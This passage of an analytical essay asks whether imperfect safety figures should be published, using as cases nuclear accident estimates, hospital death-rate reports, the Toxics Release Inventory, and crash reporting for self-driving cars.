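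Outside critics were harsher, and in 1977 the NRC appointed seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. An account from the University of Victoria quotes their conclusion that they could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but that it had "greatly understated" the uncertainty. They strongly endorsed the method but criticized the study's summary. *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history by the NRC, describes the summary's "soothing tones" as ignoring that uncertainty. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary. The decision discouraged its staff from using the method at all.

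The study's worst case was about as severe as WASH-740's. The Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility's *Rasmussen and the CANDU Reactor* gives it as 3,300 early deaths and 45,000 cases of radiation sickness, compared with 3,400 deaths and 43,000 injuries in the 1957 report. The two scenarios were not equivalent, because the reactors in the later study were larger. Still, much of the study's reassurance came from the very low probability it attached to a toll that the AEC had been trying to live down for 18 years.

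### Three Mile Island and the safety goals

On March 28, 1979, two months after the withdrawal, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, while misleading instrument readings led the operators to believe the valve was closed. They shut down pumps the reactor needed. Rasmussen's team had identified small losses of coolant and human error as major dangers, although it had studied a different reactor design and had not predicted this exact sequence. It had also correctly predicted that the containment building could hold in most of the radioactivity after severe core damage.

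The official inquiries called for more use of risk assessment, and the NRC funded research on the gaps that Lewis's group had found, including earthquakes, fires and human error. In 1986 the NRC adopted a policy statement on safety goals, one of which is that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to the average nearby resident's risk of sudden accidental death. The *Reactor Safety Study* put the risk of death from all accidents at one in 1,600 a year, so the limit for reactor accidents is about one in 1.6 million a year. A plant can meet this goal by making accidents either less likely or less harmful.

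A 1990 study of five plants drew on 15 more years of data and found them safer than the 1975 estimates had suggested. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had admitted that the peer review of the 1975 study was inadequate, and this time it had a committee of American and foreign experts check the work. In 1995, 38 years after WASH-740, the NRC called for wider use of these methods in all its regulation, as far as the data allowed. It uses the estimates to decide, for example, whether a plant may change its approved design or procedures. It also keeps older rules that require backup systems and physical barriers whatever the calculated probability, in case the calculation is wrong. At Fukushima in 2011, a single tsunami disabled the emergency power on which the cooling systems depended, and three reactors melted down.

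### Would publishing the update have helped?

The best evidence that publishing the update would have done harm is the public reaction to the original WASH-740. Time magazine wrote that the report was full of careful qualifications but had probably turned more people against nuclear plants than any critic's argument. Robert Budnitz, a member of the Lewis group, recalled that opponents had come to believe every meltdown would contaminate an area the size of Pennsylvania, which Brookhaven had meant as an extreme case. A figure of 45,000 deaths would have been easier to remember than the failures it assumed. Public alarm could also have caused deaths if it had led utilities to burn more coal, since air pollution kills people every year even without an accident. Walker adds that the update contained no major technical discovery, so engineers lost little by not seeing it.

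But orders for reactors boomed in the 1960s despite WASH-740, and Walker found that opponents of the plants proposed at Ravenswood in New York and at Bodega Bay and Malibu in California rarely mentioned its findings. *Time* made its judgment years later, when the AEC was losing the public's trust for several reasons, including its secrecy. The public still learned of the figure of 45,000 deaths, and that the agency had concealed it.

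The consequence estimate was also useful without a probability. People who plan evacuations, set insurance limits or decide whether to build a reactor near a city need to know how bad an accident could be. In 1965 Congress extended the Price-Anderson Act for ten years and kept the limit at $560 million, about 3 percent of Brookhaven's new $17 billion estimate. That estimate might not have changed the vote, since the earlier one of $7 billion was already far above the limit, but Congress had asked for the new estimate.

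Brookhaven's assumption that containment could fail also deserved public scrutiny. In 1966, a year after the AEC shelved the update, its safety advisers recognized that a melting core in one of the new large reactors might breach the containment building. Engineers had relied on the building to make such an accident harmless, and now they had to argue that the accident was improbable. Outside experts who had read the update might have pressed for better probability estimates sooner. The AEC committed to the study that produced those estimates only after Gravel asked for the document it was hiding, so this history gives P4 little support.

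Publication would probably have hurt the industry for a while and helped the public. A good version would have listed every failure that the worst case assumed. It would also have given the one-in-500 limit and explained that this limit reflected how little experience anyone had and was not a forecast. It would have left out the range from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁶, which the AEC's own staff did not believe.

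## What imperfect figures did once published: hospital deaths and chemical releases

Because the AEC kept its 1965 accident estimates secret, nobody can measure what publishing them would have done. Hospital death rates and chemical releases are better tests of P3, the premise that misleading figures do more harm than no figures. In both cases, flawed figures were published, and researchers tracked how doctors, patients and factory managers responded.

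### The federal lists of hospital deaths

In March 1986 the Health Care Financing Administration (HCFA), which ran the Medicare insurance program for older Americans, released the names of hundreds of hospitals with unusual death rates. It had drawn up the lists to show Medicare's reviewers which hospitals to examine. The Los Angeles Times' *Quality Medical Data Is Better Than Ever, Hard to Obtain* (1986) reports that the agency had not meant to publish the lists but changed its mind once people learned of them. *To Publish or Not?* (Mason and Street, 2004) reports that journalists got access under the Freedom of Information Act. HCFA warned that the listed hospitals did not necessarily give poor care, but the press apparently ignored this.

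The agency had compared each hospital's deaths in 1984 with a prediction based on its bills to Medicare. A bill records a patient's age and diagnosis but little about how ill the patient was. A hospital that takes the sickest patients may therefore have more deaths than predicted, however good its doctors are. D Magazine reported that the American Medical Association called a later set of these figures "primitive and inadequate at best". In the Los Angeles Times' *Report Points Out Hospital Death Rates*, the president of the American Hospital Association said that publication served to "misinform, not inform" patients.

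The first lists were crude, but they identified 33 hospitals with abnormally high death rates after heart bypass surgery, in which a surgeon routes blood around blocked arteries. At 24 of them, surgeons had done fewer than 100 of these operations on Medicare patients that year, and more than 14 percent of the patients had died, compared with the 5 percent or so that HCFA had predicted. Sicker patients might explain part of such a gap, but it warranted an inspection.

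HCFA then improved its method by taking patients' other illnesses into account and counting all deaths within 30 days of admission, including those after a patient went home. It also let hospitals see their figures before publication and printed their replies. From December 1987 it published results for nearly 6,000 hospitals, not just the outliers.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, still found serious problems. HCFA sorted patients into 17 diagnosis groups and revised the groups in 1988, which moved about 30 percent of patients to different groups. Even after that change, the group for severe acute heart disease mixed diagnoses with death rates from 10 to 79 percent, according to GAO's *An Assessment of HCFA's 1988 Hospital Mortality Analyses* (1988). A hospital that saw mostly the deadlier diagnoses would look worse than it was. No one had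 established how often the hospitals with high death rates gave worse care.

California's results give some idea of how reliable the figures were. In 1987, 31 of its larger hospitals had higher overall death rates than predicted, and ten of those had also exceeded their predictions in 1986. Since only about 3 percent of hospitals nationwide exceeded their predicted range, chance alone would have produced about one repeat. The overall rates therefore reflected a lasting difference between hospitals, though it may have been sicker patients rather than worse care. The rates for single diseases were much less reliable. The *Los Angeles Times* listed 19 California hospitals with high death rates for severe acute heart disease or lung disease in 1987, and none of them had a high rate for the same disease the year before.

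Mason and Street cite a study that found HCFA had wrongly labeled about half of its high-mortality hospitals, because it had not adjusted properly for differences in their patients. The label was therefore too unreliable to judge a hospital by, but it was a good guide to where inspectors should look first, because only a few percent of hospitals received it. HCFA called the statistics "screening tools".

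The harm to wrongly labeled hospitals seems to have been small, at least in lost patients. Mennemeyer, Morrisey and Howard (1997), in *Death and reputation*, found that the releases had a very small but statistically significant effect on how many patients hospitals treated. HCFA stopped publishing the figures in 1993 after continued criticism of its data.

In 2007, 14 years later, its successor agency tried again with death rates for heart attack and heart failure, still relying on billing data. Klein, writing for the Commonwealth Fund, a health care foundation, reports that the public learned only whether each hospital did better than, worse than or about as well as an average hospital would. More than 98 percent fell in the middle category, and only seven hospitals in the country did worse than expected on heart attacks. The agency blended small hospitals' results with those of all hospitals,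 which protected small hospitals from a run of bad luck but also hid those that did badly because they had too little practice. The new figures were fairer to hospitals than the old ones, but they gave patients too little information to justify the 14-year wait.

### How risk adjustment works

New York State tried to answer the objection about sicker patients before it published anything. From 1989 its health department collected clinical details on every bypass patient, such as whether the patient had diabetes, kidney failure or an earlier heart attack. A statistical model used these details to estimate each patient's chance of dying. Adding up the chances for all of a hospital's patients gives its expected deaths, and the published figure is

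risk-adjusted death rate = (observed deaths / expected deaths) × statewide death rate.

*Association Between Physician Online Rating and Quality of Care* gives the same formula for the five states that were publishing such figures in 2015.

Suppose that an ordinary patient has a 2 percent chance of dying, a high-risk patient has a 10 percent chance, and the statewide death rate is 3 percent. Two hospitals each perform 500 operations:

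| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary patients | 250 | 475 |
| High-risk patients | 250 | 25 |
| Expected deaths | 5 + 25 = 30 | 9.5 + 2.5 = 12 |
| Observed deaths | 24 | 16 |
| Raw death rate | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Risk-adjusted death rate | 24/30 × 3% = 2.4% | 16/12 × 3% = 4.0% |

Hospital B looks safer than Hospital A on the raw figures, but adjusting for patients' risk reverses the ranking. B had a third more deaths than expected, and A had a fifth fewer.

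The adjustment also gives hospitals a new way to cheat. If Hospital B records 50 of its ordinary patients as high-risk, its expected deaths rise from 12 to 16 and its adjusted rate falls to 3 percent, the state average, even though its patients fare no better. New York guarded against this by checking samples of the data against medical records. California relied on routine hospital records for its reports, and Mason and Street note that errors and omissions in those records led to wrong estimates of risk-adjusted death rates.

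### How a newspaper opened the surgeons' records

In December 1990 New York published risk-adjusted death rates for each hospital but not for each surgeon. The newspaper *Newsday* sued for the surgeons' figures under the state's Freedom of Information Law. Chassin, Hannan and DeBuono, who had worked on the program, recall the dispute in *M.D.'s Describe Concerns About Public Release of Outcome Statistics* (1996). The health department resisted because most surgeons did too few operations a year for their death rates to mean much.

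Luck alone can make an average surgeon look perfect one year and dangerous the next. If a surgeon does 50 operations a year and each patient has a 3 percent chance of dying, the chance of a year with no deaths is 0.97⁵⁰, or about 22 percent. The same surgeon has about a 6 percent chance of losing four or more patients, which would be a death rate of at least 8 percent.

The department lost, and *Newsday* published the figures in December 1991. Doctors were furious, and the state's cardiac advisory committee voted to recommend that hospitals hide surgeons' identities in the data they submitted, which could have ended the program's work on surgeons. Instead, the two sides agreed in 1992 to combine three years of results and to name only surgeons who had done at least 200 operations at one hospital in that time. Over 200 operations, the average surgeon's chance of having no deaths falls to about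 one in 400, and the chance of a death rate of 8 percent or more is even smaller.

The department had been right that the figures were too noisy, but the lawsuit led to better ones. Within about a year of losing in court, the state had a format that it and the doctors could accept. Press coverage improved too. Early stories had ranked hospitals on meaningless differences of a few tenths of a percentage point, but from 1992 the department put much more effort into explaining the data to reporters.

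### Whether the reports saved lives

Deaths after bypass surgery in New York fell sharply. Hannan, Kumar and colleagues examined the decline in *The Decline in Coronary Artery Bypass Graft Surgery Mortality*, using data on all 57,187 patients who had bypass surgery alone at the state's 30 hospitals performing it from 1989 through 1992. Cost Management for Cardiac Care's *NY hospitals offer benchmark for CABG* (1997) reports the state's finding that the risk-adjusted death rate dropped by more than 40 percent in five years.

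Bypass surgery was getting safer across the country, however, so only part of this fall can be due to the reports. *Publishing CABG results may mean better outcomes* summarizes a study of Medicare patients in which death rates fell by 33 percent in New York and 19 percent nationally. More than half of New York's improvement might therefore have happened without the reports, but the remainder is still a large gain.

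*Provider profiling and quality improvement efforts in coronary artery bypass graft surgery*, a later study by Hannan, adds some support. It found that between 1994 and 1999, risk-adjusted mortality fell significantly in New Jersey, the only region studied that started a program in those years, and stayed about the same in the others. Hannan helped design New York's model and so had a stake in the answer, but the timing in New Jersey is hard to dismiss. Cleveland's hospitals joined a voluntary reporting program in the 1990s, but according to *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes*, their death rates fell no faster than those in the rest of Ohio.

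If the reports did help in New York, it was probably not mainly because patients chose better hospitals. In 1989, 8.7 percent of bypass patients went to hospitals with significantly high death rates, and in 1993, 9.5 percent did. In Pennsylvania, which began publishing in 1992, a survey found that only 12 percent of bypass patients had known about the reports before surgery, and fewer than 1 percent knew how their own hospital or surgeon had scored. In *'Managed competition'* (1997), Chassin credits New York's improvement to peer pressure and to the health department's work with hospitals. Mason and Street report that poorly performing hospitals changed how they worked and that some of the weaker surgeons left.

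### The patients whom surgeons avoided

These studies of falling death rates mostly looked at people who had the operation, so they could miss deaths among the sickest patients if surgeons responded to the reports by refusing to operate on them. For example, a hospital might admit 100 people with heart disease. Eighty of them have a 2 percent chance of dying if they have surgery. The other 20 have a 10 percent chance with surgery and a 25 percent chance without it. If the surgeons operate on everyone, they can expect 3.6 deaths, a rate of 3.6 percent. If they refuse the 20 sickest, the death rate among surgical patients drops to 2 percent, but the expected deaths among all 100 people rise to 6.6.

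Perfect risk adjustment would remove the reward for refusing severely ill patients. But surgeons can see dangers that are missing from the records, and they may also fear that a few unlucky deaths will ruin their careers. In a survey of Pennsylvania heart surgeons, 63 percent said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients.

In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) avoided this problem by following nearly 1.8 million elderly Medicare patients who entered a hospital with a heart attack between 1987 and 1994, whether or not they had surgery. Hospitals cannot easily turn away heart attack patients, so the reports should not have changed who was in this group. The study compared changes in patients' results in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states.

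After the reports began, bypass patients in the two states were healthier than expected from the trend elsewhere. Their hospital spending in the year before the operation, a rough measure of illness, was 4 to 5 percent lower. Heart attack patients became slightly more likely to have a bypass, but the whole increase was among people who had not been in a hospital the year before. Doctors performed fewer angioplasties, which widen blocked arteries without open surgery, on sicker patients. These patients returned to the hospital with heart failure more often, by about 2.3 percentage points on a base of 9.4 percent, and had more repeat heart attacks. The effect on deaths was less clear, as mortality among all heart attack patients rose by about 0.45 percentage points from 33 percent, which was borderline statistically significant.

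The reports also led to more of the sickest heart attack patients being treated at teaching hospitals, a benefit that earlier studies had missed. Dranove and colleagues still concluded that the reports did more harm than good, at least in the short run. Their finding is the best evidence for P3 from either hospitals or chemicals.

For every 100 sicker patients, doctors performed about 1.6 fewer angioplasties and roughly the same number of bypasses, yet about two more patients were readmitted with heart failure. The drop in procedures is too small to explain that increase, even if each missing one would have prevented a readmission. Delays in treatment may have contributed, and Dranove and colleagues suggest that care probably changed in other ways they could not observe.

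They also argue that surgeons' choice of healthier patients explains the fall in deaths that earlier studies had found. Among bypass patients alone, they too found that mortality fell by about one percentage point, but they adjusted this comparison for little more than age, sex, race and rural residence. New York's own figures adjusted for many clinical risk factors, so avoiding visibly sick patients would not have lowered the figures much. Surgeons could have distorted them only by turning away patients who were sicker than their records showed, and nobody knows how many such patients they turned away.

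The evidence about access to care also conflicts. The Medicare study that compared New York with the rest of the country found no sign that high-risk patients had to leave the state or had more trouble getting surgery, while other researchers found that some high-risk patients were going to Ohio. The reports probably made surgery safer for those who had it, but in the first few years they probably also kept some very sick patients from getting treatment they needed. It is still uncertain which effect was larger, and a study that ends in 1994 can't show what happened later.

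Dranove and colleagues suggest reporting deaths among everyone admitted with an illness rather than everyone who has an operation. In the example with 100 patients, refusing the 20 sickest would then raise the hospital's published death rate from 3.6 to 6.6 percent. Counting deaths after discharge fixes another flaw. The Cleveland program published deaths in the hospital, and Mason and Street cite a study which found that for most conditions deaths merely shifted to the weeks after patients went home.

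Deaths from heart surgery have since become so rare that death rates are a poor way to tell good surgeons from bad ones, according to *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, a recent review. Many programs therefore also report complications such as strokes and kidney failure.

### Pounds of toxic chemicals

The Toxics Release Inventory started with a much simpler measure. The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986 was mainly about chemical accidents, but Congress added a late requirement that manufacturers report how many pounds of each listed chemical they released every year. *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States* (Graham and Miller, 2001) recounts that neither the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) nor most environmental groups took much interest in the requirement. To save time, Congress created the list of chemicals by combining two that New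 Jersey and Maryland had made for other purposes.

In 1985 Congressman Henry Waxman estimated that industry released 80 million pounds of toxic chemicals into the air each year, and by his account industry called this "environmental paranoia". The factories' own first reports came to 2.7 billion pounds, about 34 times as much. The reported figures were often estimates rather than measurements, but even if the total was twice the true amount, the true amount would still have been about 17 times Waxman's estimate.

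Reported releases then fell by 46 percent between 1988 and 1999, with most of the drop in the first five years. Newspapers and campaigners used the data to list the top polluters, and executives who found their companies on a list wanted to be off it by the next year. In 1991 the EPA began asking companies to cut their releases voluntarily. *The Pollution Prevention Act of 1990* (Grayson, 1992) describes the agency's 33/50 initiative, which aimed for a 50 percent reduction in 17 high-priority chemicals by 1995. Fung and O'Rourke, in *Reinventing Environmental Regulation from the Grassroots Up*, call the inventory "populist maximin regulation" because public pressure falls on the worst performers. Later figures fit that description. From 1995 to 1997, facilities that had reported more than 100,000 pounds of releases and transfers cut them by 7 percent, while smaller ones reported a 4 percent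 increase.

It is much harder to say how much of the 46 percent was due to disclosure. The inventory covered the whole country at once, so unlike with the bypass reports, there were no states without it for comparison. Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, partly because of the inventory's first results. Three pulp and paper mills accounted for 40 percent of the national fall in water discharges. One closed, one cut production because of weak demand, and one installed new equipment under a legal settlement with the EPA.

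Some reductions existed only on paper. A factory could relabel "recycling", which it had to report, as "in-process recovery", which it did not. Graham and Miller cite a study which found that half of the reductions in factories' reported waste between 1991 and 1994 came from changes like this. New estimating methods that the pulp and paper industry adopted in 1994 had the opposite effect, raising some mills' reported methanol emissions tenfold.

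### What pounds leave out

A manufacturer near the top of a list of polluters could fairly object that a pound of one chemical may be far more dangerous than a pound of another. The inventory gave companies no particular reason to cut their most harmful releases first, and they could improve their totals by switching to a toxic chemical the inventory did not cover. Officials and environmental groups tried to explain that the biggest polluters by weight were not necessarily the most dangerous, but few people seem to have noticed.

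The totals could mislead in other ways. Metal mines did not have to report until 1998. Once they did, 108 of them accounted for about half of all the pounds in the inventory, and they disposed of almost all of it on their own land. In 2002 reported releases rose by 5 percent. According to *Toxic Activism*, a commentary by the Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, they would have fallen by 3 percent without the waste from one copper smelter that had shut down.

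Overall, companies do not seem to have cut harmless releases while keeping the dangerous ones, which was the worst fear about an unweighted measure. Between 1995 and 1999, releases of known or suspected carcinogens fell by 16 percent, compared with 7 percent for all chemicals. Within that group, however, releases of formaldehyde rose by 22 percent and those of styrene by 26 percent.

Congress could not have weighted the pounds properly in 1986, because scientists knew little about the relative risks of most of the listed chemicals. A large program to speed up toxicity testing began only in the late 1990s. By then others were already adding weights to the published data. In 1998 the advocacy group Environmental Defense launched a website called Scorecard, which combined the inventory with information on toxicity and exposure and let people rank the polluters near their homes. The head of the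 chemical industry's trade association almost immediately warned its members that they would have to cut their releases further.

The EPA used the same data to build its own model, called Risk-Screening Environmental Indicators. It multiplies the pounds of each chemical released by a toxicity weight, then accounts for where the chemical travels and how many people it could reach. If one plant releases 100,000 pounds of a chemical with a weight of 1, and another releases 1,000 pounds of a chemical with a weight of 1,000, the first is 100 times worse by pounds. But their weighted scores are 100,000 and 1,000,000, which makes the second ten times worse. The order may change again if the second plant is in a desert and the first is beside a town. The weights are debatable, but anyone who disagrees with them can apply different ones to the raw pounds. If the law had delayed reporting until the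 weights were settled, nobody would have had the data to calculate these scores.

### What separated help from harm

Accuracy does not explain these results very well. New York's bypass reports were the most carefully adjusted of the three sets of figures, yet they are the only ones for which researchers found evidence that publication caused serious physical harm. The Toxics Release Inventory, which reported releases in pounds, was the crudest measure of danger and probably did the most good.

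The figures differed mainly in how they could be improved. A factory could most easily lower its reported pounds of chemicals by releasing less or by changing its bookkeeping, which misled readers but did not add to the pollution. A surgeon could lower a death rate by operating better or by refusing a patient who needed surgery. Cigarette companies used an even worse method, lowering their tar ratings with ventilation holes that left smokers' actual doses about the same. It is therefore worth asking, before an imperfect figure is published, how it could most easily be improved and who would be harmed. The chemical inventory could have caused similar harm if factories had switched to unlisted chemicals, though Graham and Miller describe this as an incentive and do not measure how often it happened.

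Who could use the figures also mattered. Patients mostly ignored hospital death rates, but hospital managers and health officials in New York had the clinical details they needed to find out what was going wrong. The federal lists were based on billing records, which did little to help a hospital work out why its patients were dying. At chemical plants, the managers who had to add up the pounds of chemicals released could also reduce them.

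Revising the figures helped when it addressed the right error. New York's three-year averages reduced the effect of chance, which was the department's main objection to naming surgeons, but they did not help patients whom surgeons were afraid to operate on. The federal government revised its method several times and then stopped publishing its figures, although they had done little measurable harm. The evidence supports P3 for the first years of the bypass reports, where the remedy was to count the patients who never had surgery, but not for the federal lists or the chemical inventory.

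## Reporting incidents instead of scores: driverless cars

A regulator can ask companies for accounts of events instead of figures, even if P2 is right that published figures will mislead without an agreed metric. American regulators have done this with self-driving cars since 2014, when nobody had agreed how to score their safety. Companies had to report crashes and the occasions when a human took over from the software. Readers who wanted to know which cars were safest divided the events by the miles driven, which turned the reports into a metric. Crashes per mile made a much better metric than takeovers per mile.

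### Takeovers per mile in California

Companies usually test a self-driving car with a safety driver at the wheel before they let it drive alone. From 2014 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) made them report each year how far their test cars had driven and how often the autonomous mode had "disengaged". The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as a deactivation of that mode because the technology had failed or safety required it.

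Suppose company A's drivers take over 100 times in 200,000 miles and company B's take over 20 times in the same distance. This doesn't show that B's cars are better, because A may be testing in downtown San Francisco while B drives around quiet suburbs, or A may have told its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt. When the California DMV announced the reports for the year to November 2025 in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), it warned that they were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

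A company could also improve its rate without improving its cars. It could do its hardest testing in simulation, on private roads or in another state, none of which the reports covered. It could leave out a takeover that it judged merely cautious. The rule left room for this. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the later rule change describes the rule as covering any deactivation, even a routine one, but the definition in the regulation is much narrower. Most dangerously, a company could discourage its safety drivers from taking over, much as a surgeon could lower a death rate by refusing a very sick patient.

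California no longer requires disengagement reports. Companies told the DMV that many takeovers were routine or discretionary and were of little use for judging safety. The DMV agreed. Its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the replacement rules on April 28. During tests with a safety driver, companies now report only takeovers prompted by a malfunction. For cars with nobody at the wheel, they report each time a car becomes immobilized. They must also report hard braking and miles traveled. The DMV gave them 120 days after the rules took effect to start these reports.

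A hard-braking event occurs when a car on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more slows by at least 3 meters per second (about 7 mph) while braking harder than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second. Two companies that apply this definition should count the same events, so it is more reliable than the old one. It may not be a more valid measure of safety, since braking hard for a child is the right response. The DMV narrowed its original definition partly because it feared counts of harmless braking would mislead the public.

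### The federal crash order

A crash is harder to explain away than a takeover. In June 2021 NHTSA, the agency behind the tire grades and rollover stars, ordered companies nationwide to report crashes involving automated driving. *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) replaced the original order that August. It covers both systems that do all the driving and driver-assistance systems that a human must supervise.

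The threshold for reporting a driverless car crash was very low. Waymo, a robotaxi company, describes it as any physical contact that caused, or allegedly caused, damage, injury or death. Even scraping the car's underside while turning into a parking lot counted as a crash, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers.

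NHTSA loosened the order, effective June 16, 2025. It dropped the one-day deadline, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Companies now have five days to report the most severe crashes and report other reportable crashes monthly, according to a 2026 NHTSA notice. The Automotive Service Association says they no longer have to report minor crashes with less than $1,000 of damage. NHTSA also stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash unless they had different information, and stopped requiring monthly reports from companies with no crashes. These changes removed many low-value reports, but counts from before and after June 2025 are not directly comparable.

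The order has survived so far, despite the rumors of a repeal in early 2025 mentioned in Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. California has written the June 2025 version into its own rules, so companies there would have to keep reporting even if NHTSA withdrew the order. NHTSA restored a field for the crash's zip code in September 2025, three months after removing it.

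Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* supported renewing the data collection in 2026 but objected that companies may still claim confidentiality for three fields: the software version, whether the car was operating within the conditions its maker designed it for, and the narrative of what happened. Withholding the narrative is the most harmful, because even without a score, readers can learn much more from an account of a crash than from the fact that one occurred.

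The order also does not require companies to report how many miles they drive. IIHS counted 159 crashes from 2021 to 2024 that were serious enough that a reasonable person would probably or possibly have reported them to the police. Waymo had 89, Cruise 50, Zoox 10 and other companies 10. Zoox may have had few crashes because its cars were safe or because it had few cars on the road. Incident counts for AI models would be just as ambiguous without figures on how much the models are used.

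Companies were easier to compare where a regulator did collect mileage. California's utilities commission, which licenses ride-hail and robotaxi services, had figures for about a million driverless miles by Waymo and three-quarters of a million by Cruise. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, used these figures to compare both companies with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. Per mile, Waymo crashed less often than the human drivers, and Cruise crashed much more often.

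### Making the human benchmark fair

Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, along with a comparison with human drivers. Through June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers, so the reduction is

1 − 0.67 / 3.77 ≈ 82%.

The human crash rate takes far more work to estimate than Waymo's. On the streets where Waymo operates, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. A robotaxi that crashed as often as the average San Francisco driver would look more than three times as dangerous as a human if an analyst used the Phoenix rate. For its human benchmark, Waymo uses local crash records, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It cannot adjust for the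 time of day, because the data on human mileage are annual averages.

People also fail to report about 32 percent of injury crashes to the police, whereas companies have strong legal reasons to report theirs. Waymo corrects for this by raising the human rate. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 (3.77 × 0.68), and Waymo's reduction would be 74 percent instead of 82. The correction is reasonable, but it uses national estimates, and the share of crashes that go unreported may differ between cities.

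An analyst also has to count the same thing for robotaxis and human drivers. A collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles. In 2022, Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A robotaxi company counts its own crashed vehicles, so comparing its rate with the 1.9 would make its cars look about 1.8 times as bad as they are.

How severe a collision must be to count matters even more. In 41 percent of the Waymo collisions reported to NHTSA, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Few people would report such a minor collision, so records of human driving include few similar ones. Injuries and airbag deployments are easier to compare with human records, but they are rarer, so measuring their rates takes longer.

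### How many miles are enough?

Let λ be the human crash rate per million miles and m the number of millions of miles a fleet has driven. If the fleet is no safer than human drivers, it should have about N = λm crashes. Luck will usually keep the actual number within 2√N of that. A fleet that cuts crashes by a fraction d should have dN fewer, so with average luck its record stands out from chance when

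dN > 2√N, that is, when N > 4/d².

If a fleet halves the crash rate, d is 0.5 and N must exceed 16. At the human rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, that takes 16/3.77, or about 4.2 million miles. The table shows the same calculation for other outcomes. It uses Waymo's estimates of the human rates for injuries and, for fatal crashes, an assumed rate of one per 100 million miles, which is roughly the American average.

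| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed if 80% fewer | If 50% fewer | If 20% fewer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any injury | 3.77 | 1.7 million | 4.2 million | 27 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 30 million | 76 million | 480 million |
| Death | 0.01 | 625 million | 1.6 billion | 10 billion |

Proving an improvement in deaths takes hundreds of times as many miles as proving one in injuries, because deaths are hundreds of times rarer. Smaller improvements also take more miles to prove, and cutting d from 0.5 to 0.2 multiplies the distance by more than six. Consistent with the table, Waymo does not yet publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven far enough. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), Waymo judged that 6.1 million miles with safety drivers were enough to show moderate to large differences only in the milder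 kinds of collision.

The IIHS study's Austin result shows how unreliable a crash rate is when it is based on too few miles. The study found that Waymo crashed 4 percent more often than human drivers in Austin, but Collision Repair Mag notes that Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there. At the study's average human rate of about 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, human drivers would have about two crashes in that distance. One crash more or less would move the result by over 40 percentage points. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84 percent fewer injury crashes there.

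Data from more miles reduces only the effect of chance. If the human benchmark is too high, the comparison will still be wrong after a billion miles, just as repeated tests could not fix the tar ratings.

### Waymo's record and the outside checks

By Waymo's count, its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over 271.3 million miles than human drivers would have had, and 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, a 95 percent reduction. They also had 93 percent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians. The improvement was smallest, at 48 percent, for rear-end collisions, where a careful driver can avoid hitting the car in front but has less control over being hit from behind.

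The IIHS study supports that explanation. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found in *Rise of the machines* that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 percent less often than human drivers did, but another vehicle ran into them only 40 percent less often. They read each crash narrative and counted only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. By that standard, Waymo had 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68 percent fewer than human drivers. The reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix but only 35 percent in San Francisco. Injury crashes overall were down 81 percent, close to Waymo's own figure.

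Using insurance claims avoids having to decide which crashes people would report to the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers. The reductions were almost as large when the comparison was with people driving recent models with modern safety features. Waymo worked on this research with the reinsurer Swiss Re, so its value as a check comes more from using different data than from being independent.

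IIHS also depended on Waymo for the mileage, and companies write the crash narratives themselves. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, tested how much the wording matters by having a language model classify the narratives. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model concluded this in only seven. Human readers may do better, but they too have only the company's account.

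Jang compared the types of crashes that automated and human-driven cars have, which does not require mileage data. The comparison cannot show which crash more often, but it covers every company. Single-vehicle crashes, such as hitting a pole, made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, and on most measures so did crashes in which one car turns across another's path. The largest reductions in Waymo's data are also for single-vehicle and intersection crashes.

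Jang also found that about 52 percent of driverless crashes involved a car with nobody inside to be injured. Among crashes from 2021 to 2024 that met a severity threshold, the absence of passengers accounted for about 42 percent of the gap between automated and human-driven cars in how often a crash injured somebody. Part of Waymo's lower injury rate therefore probably comes from carrying fewer people. That is unlikely to be the main reason, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle also fell by 82 percent.

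Strong evidence now shows that Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers on city streets. This evidence does not apply to other companies or other kinds of road.

### The freeway suspension

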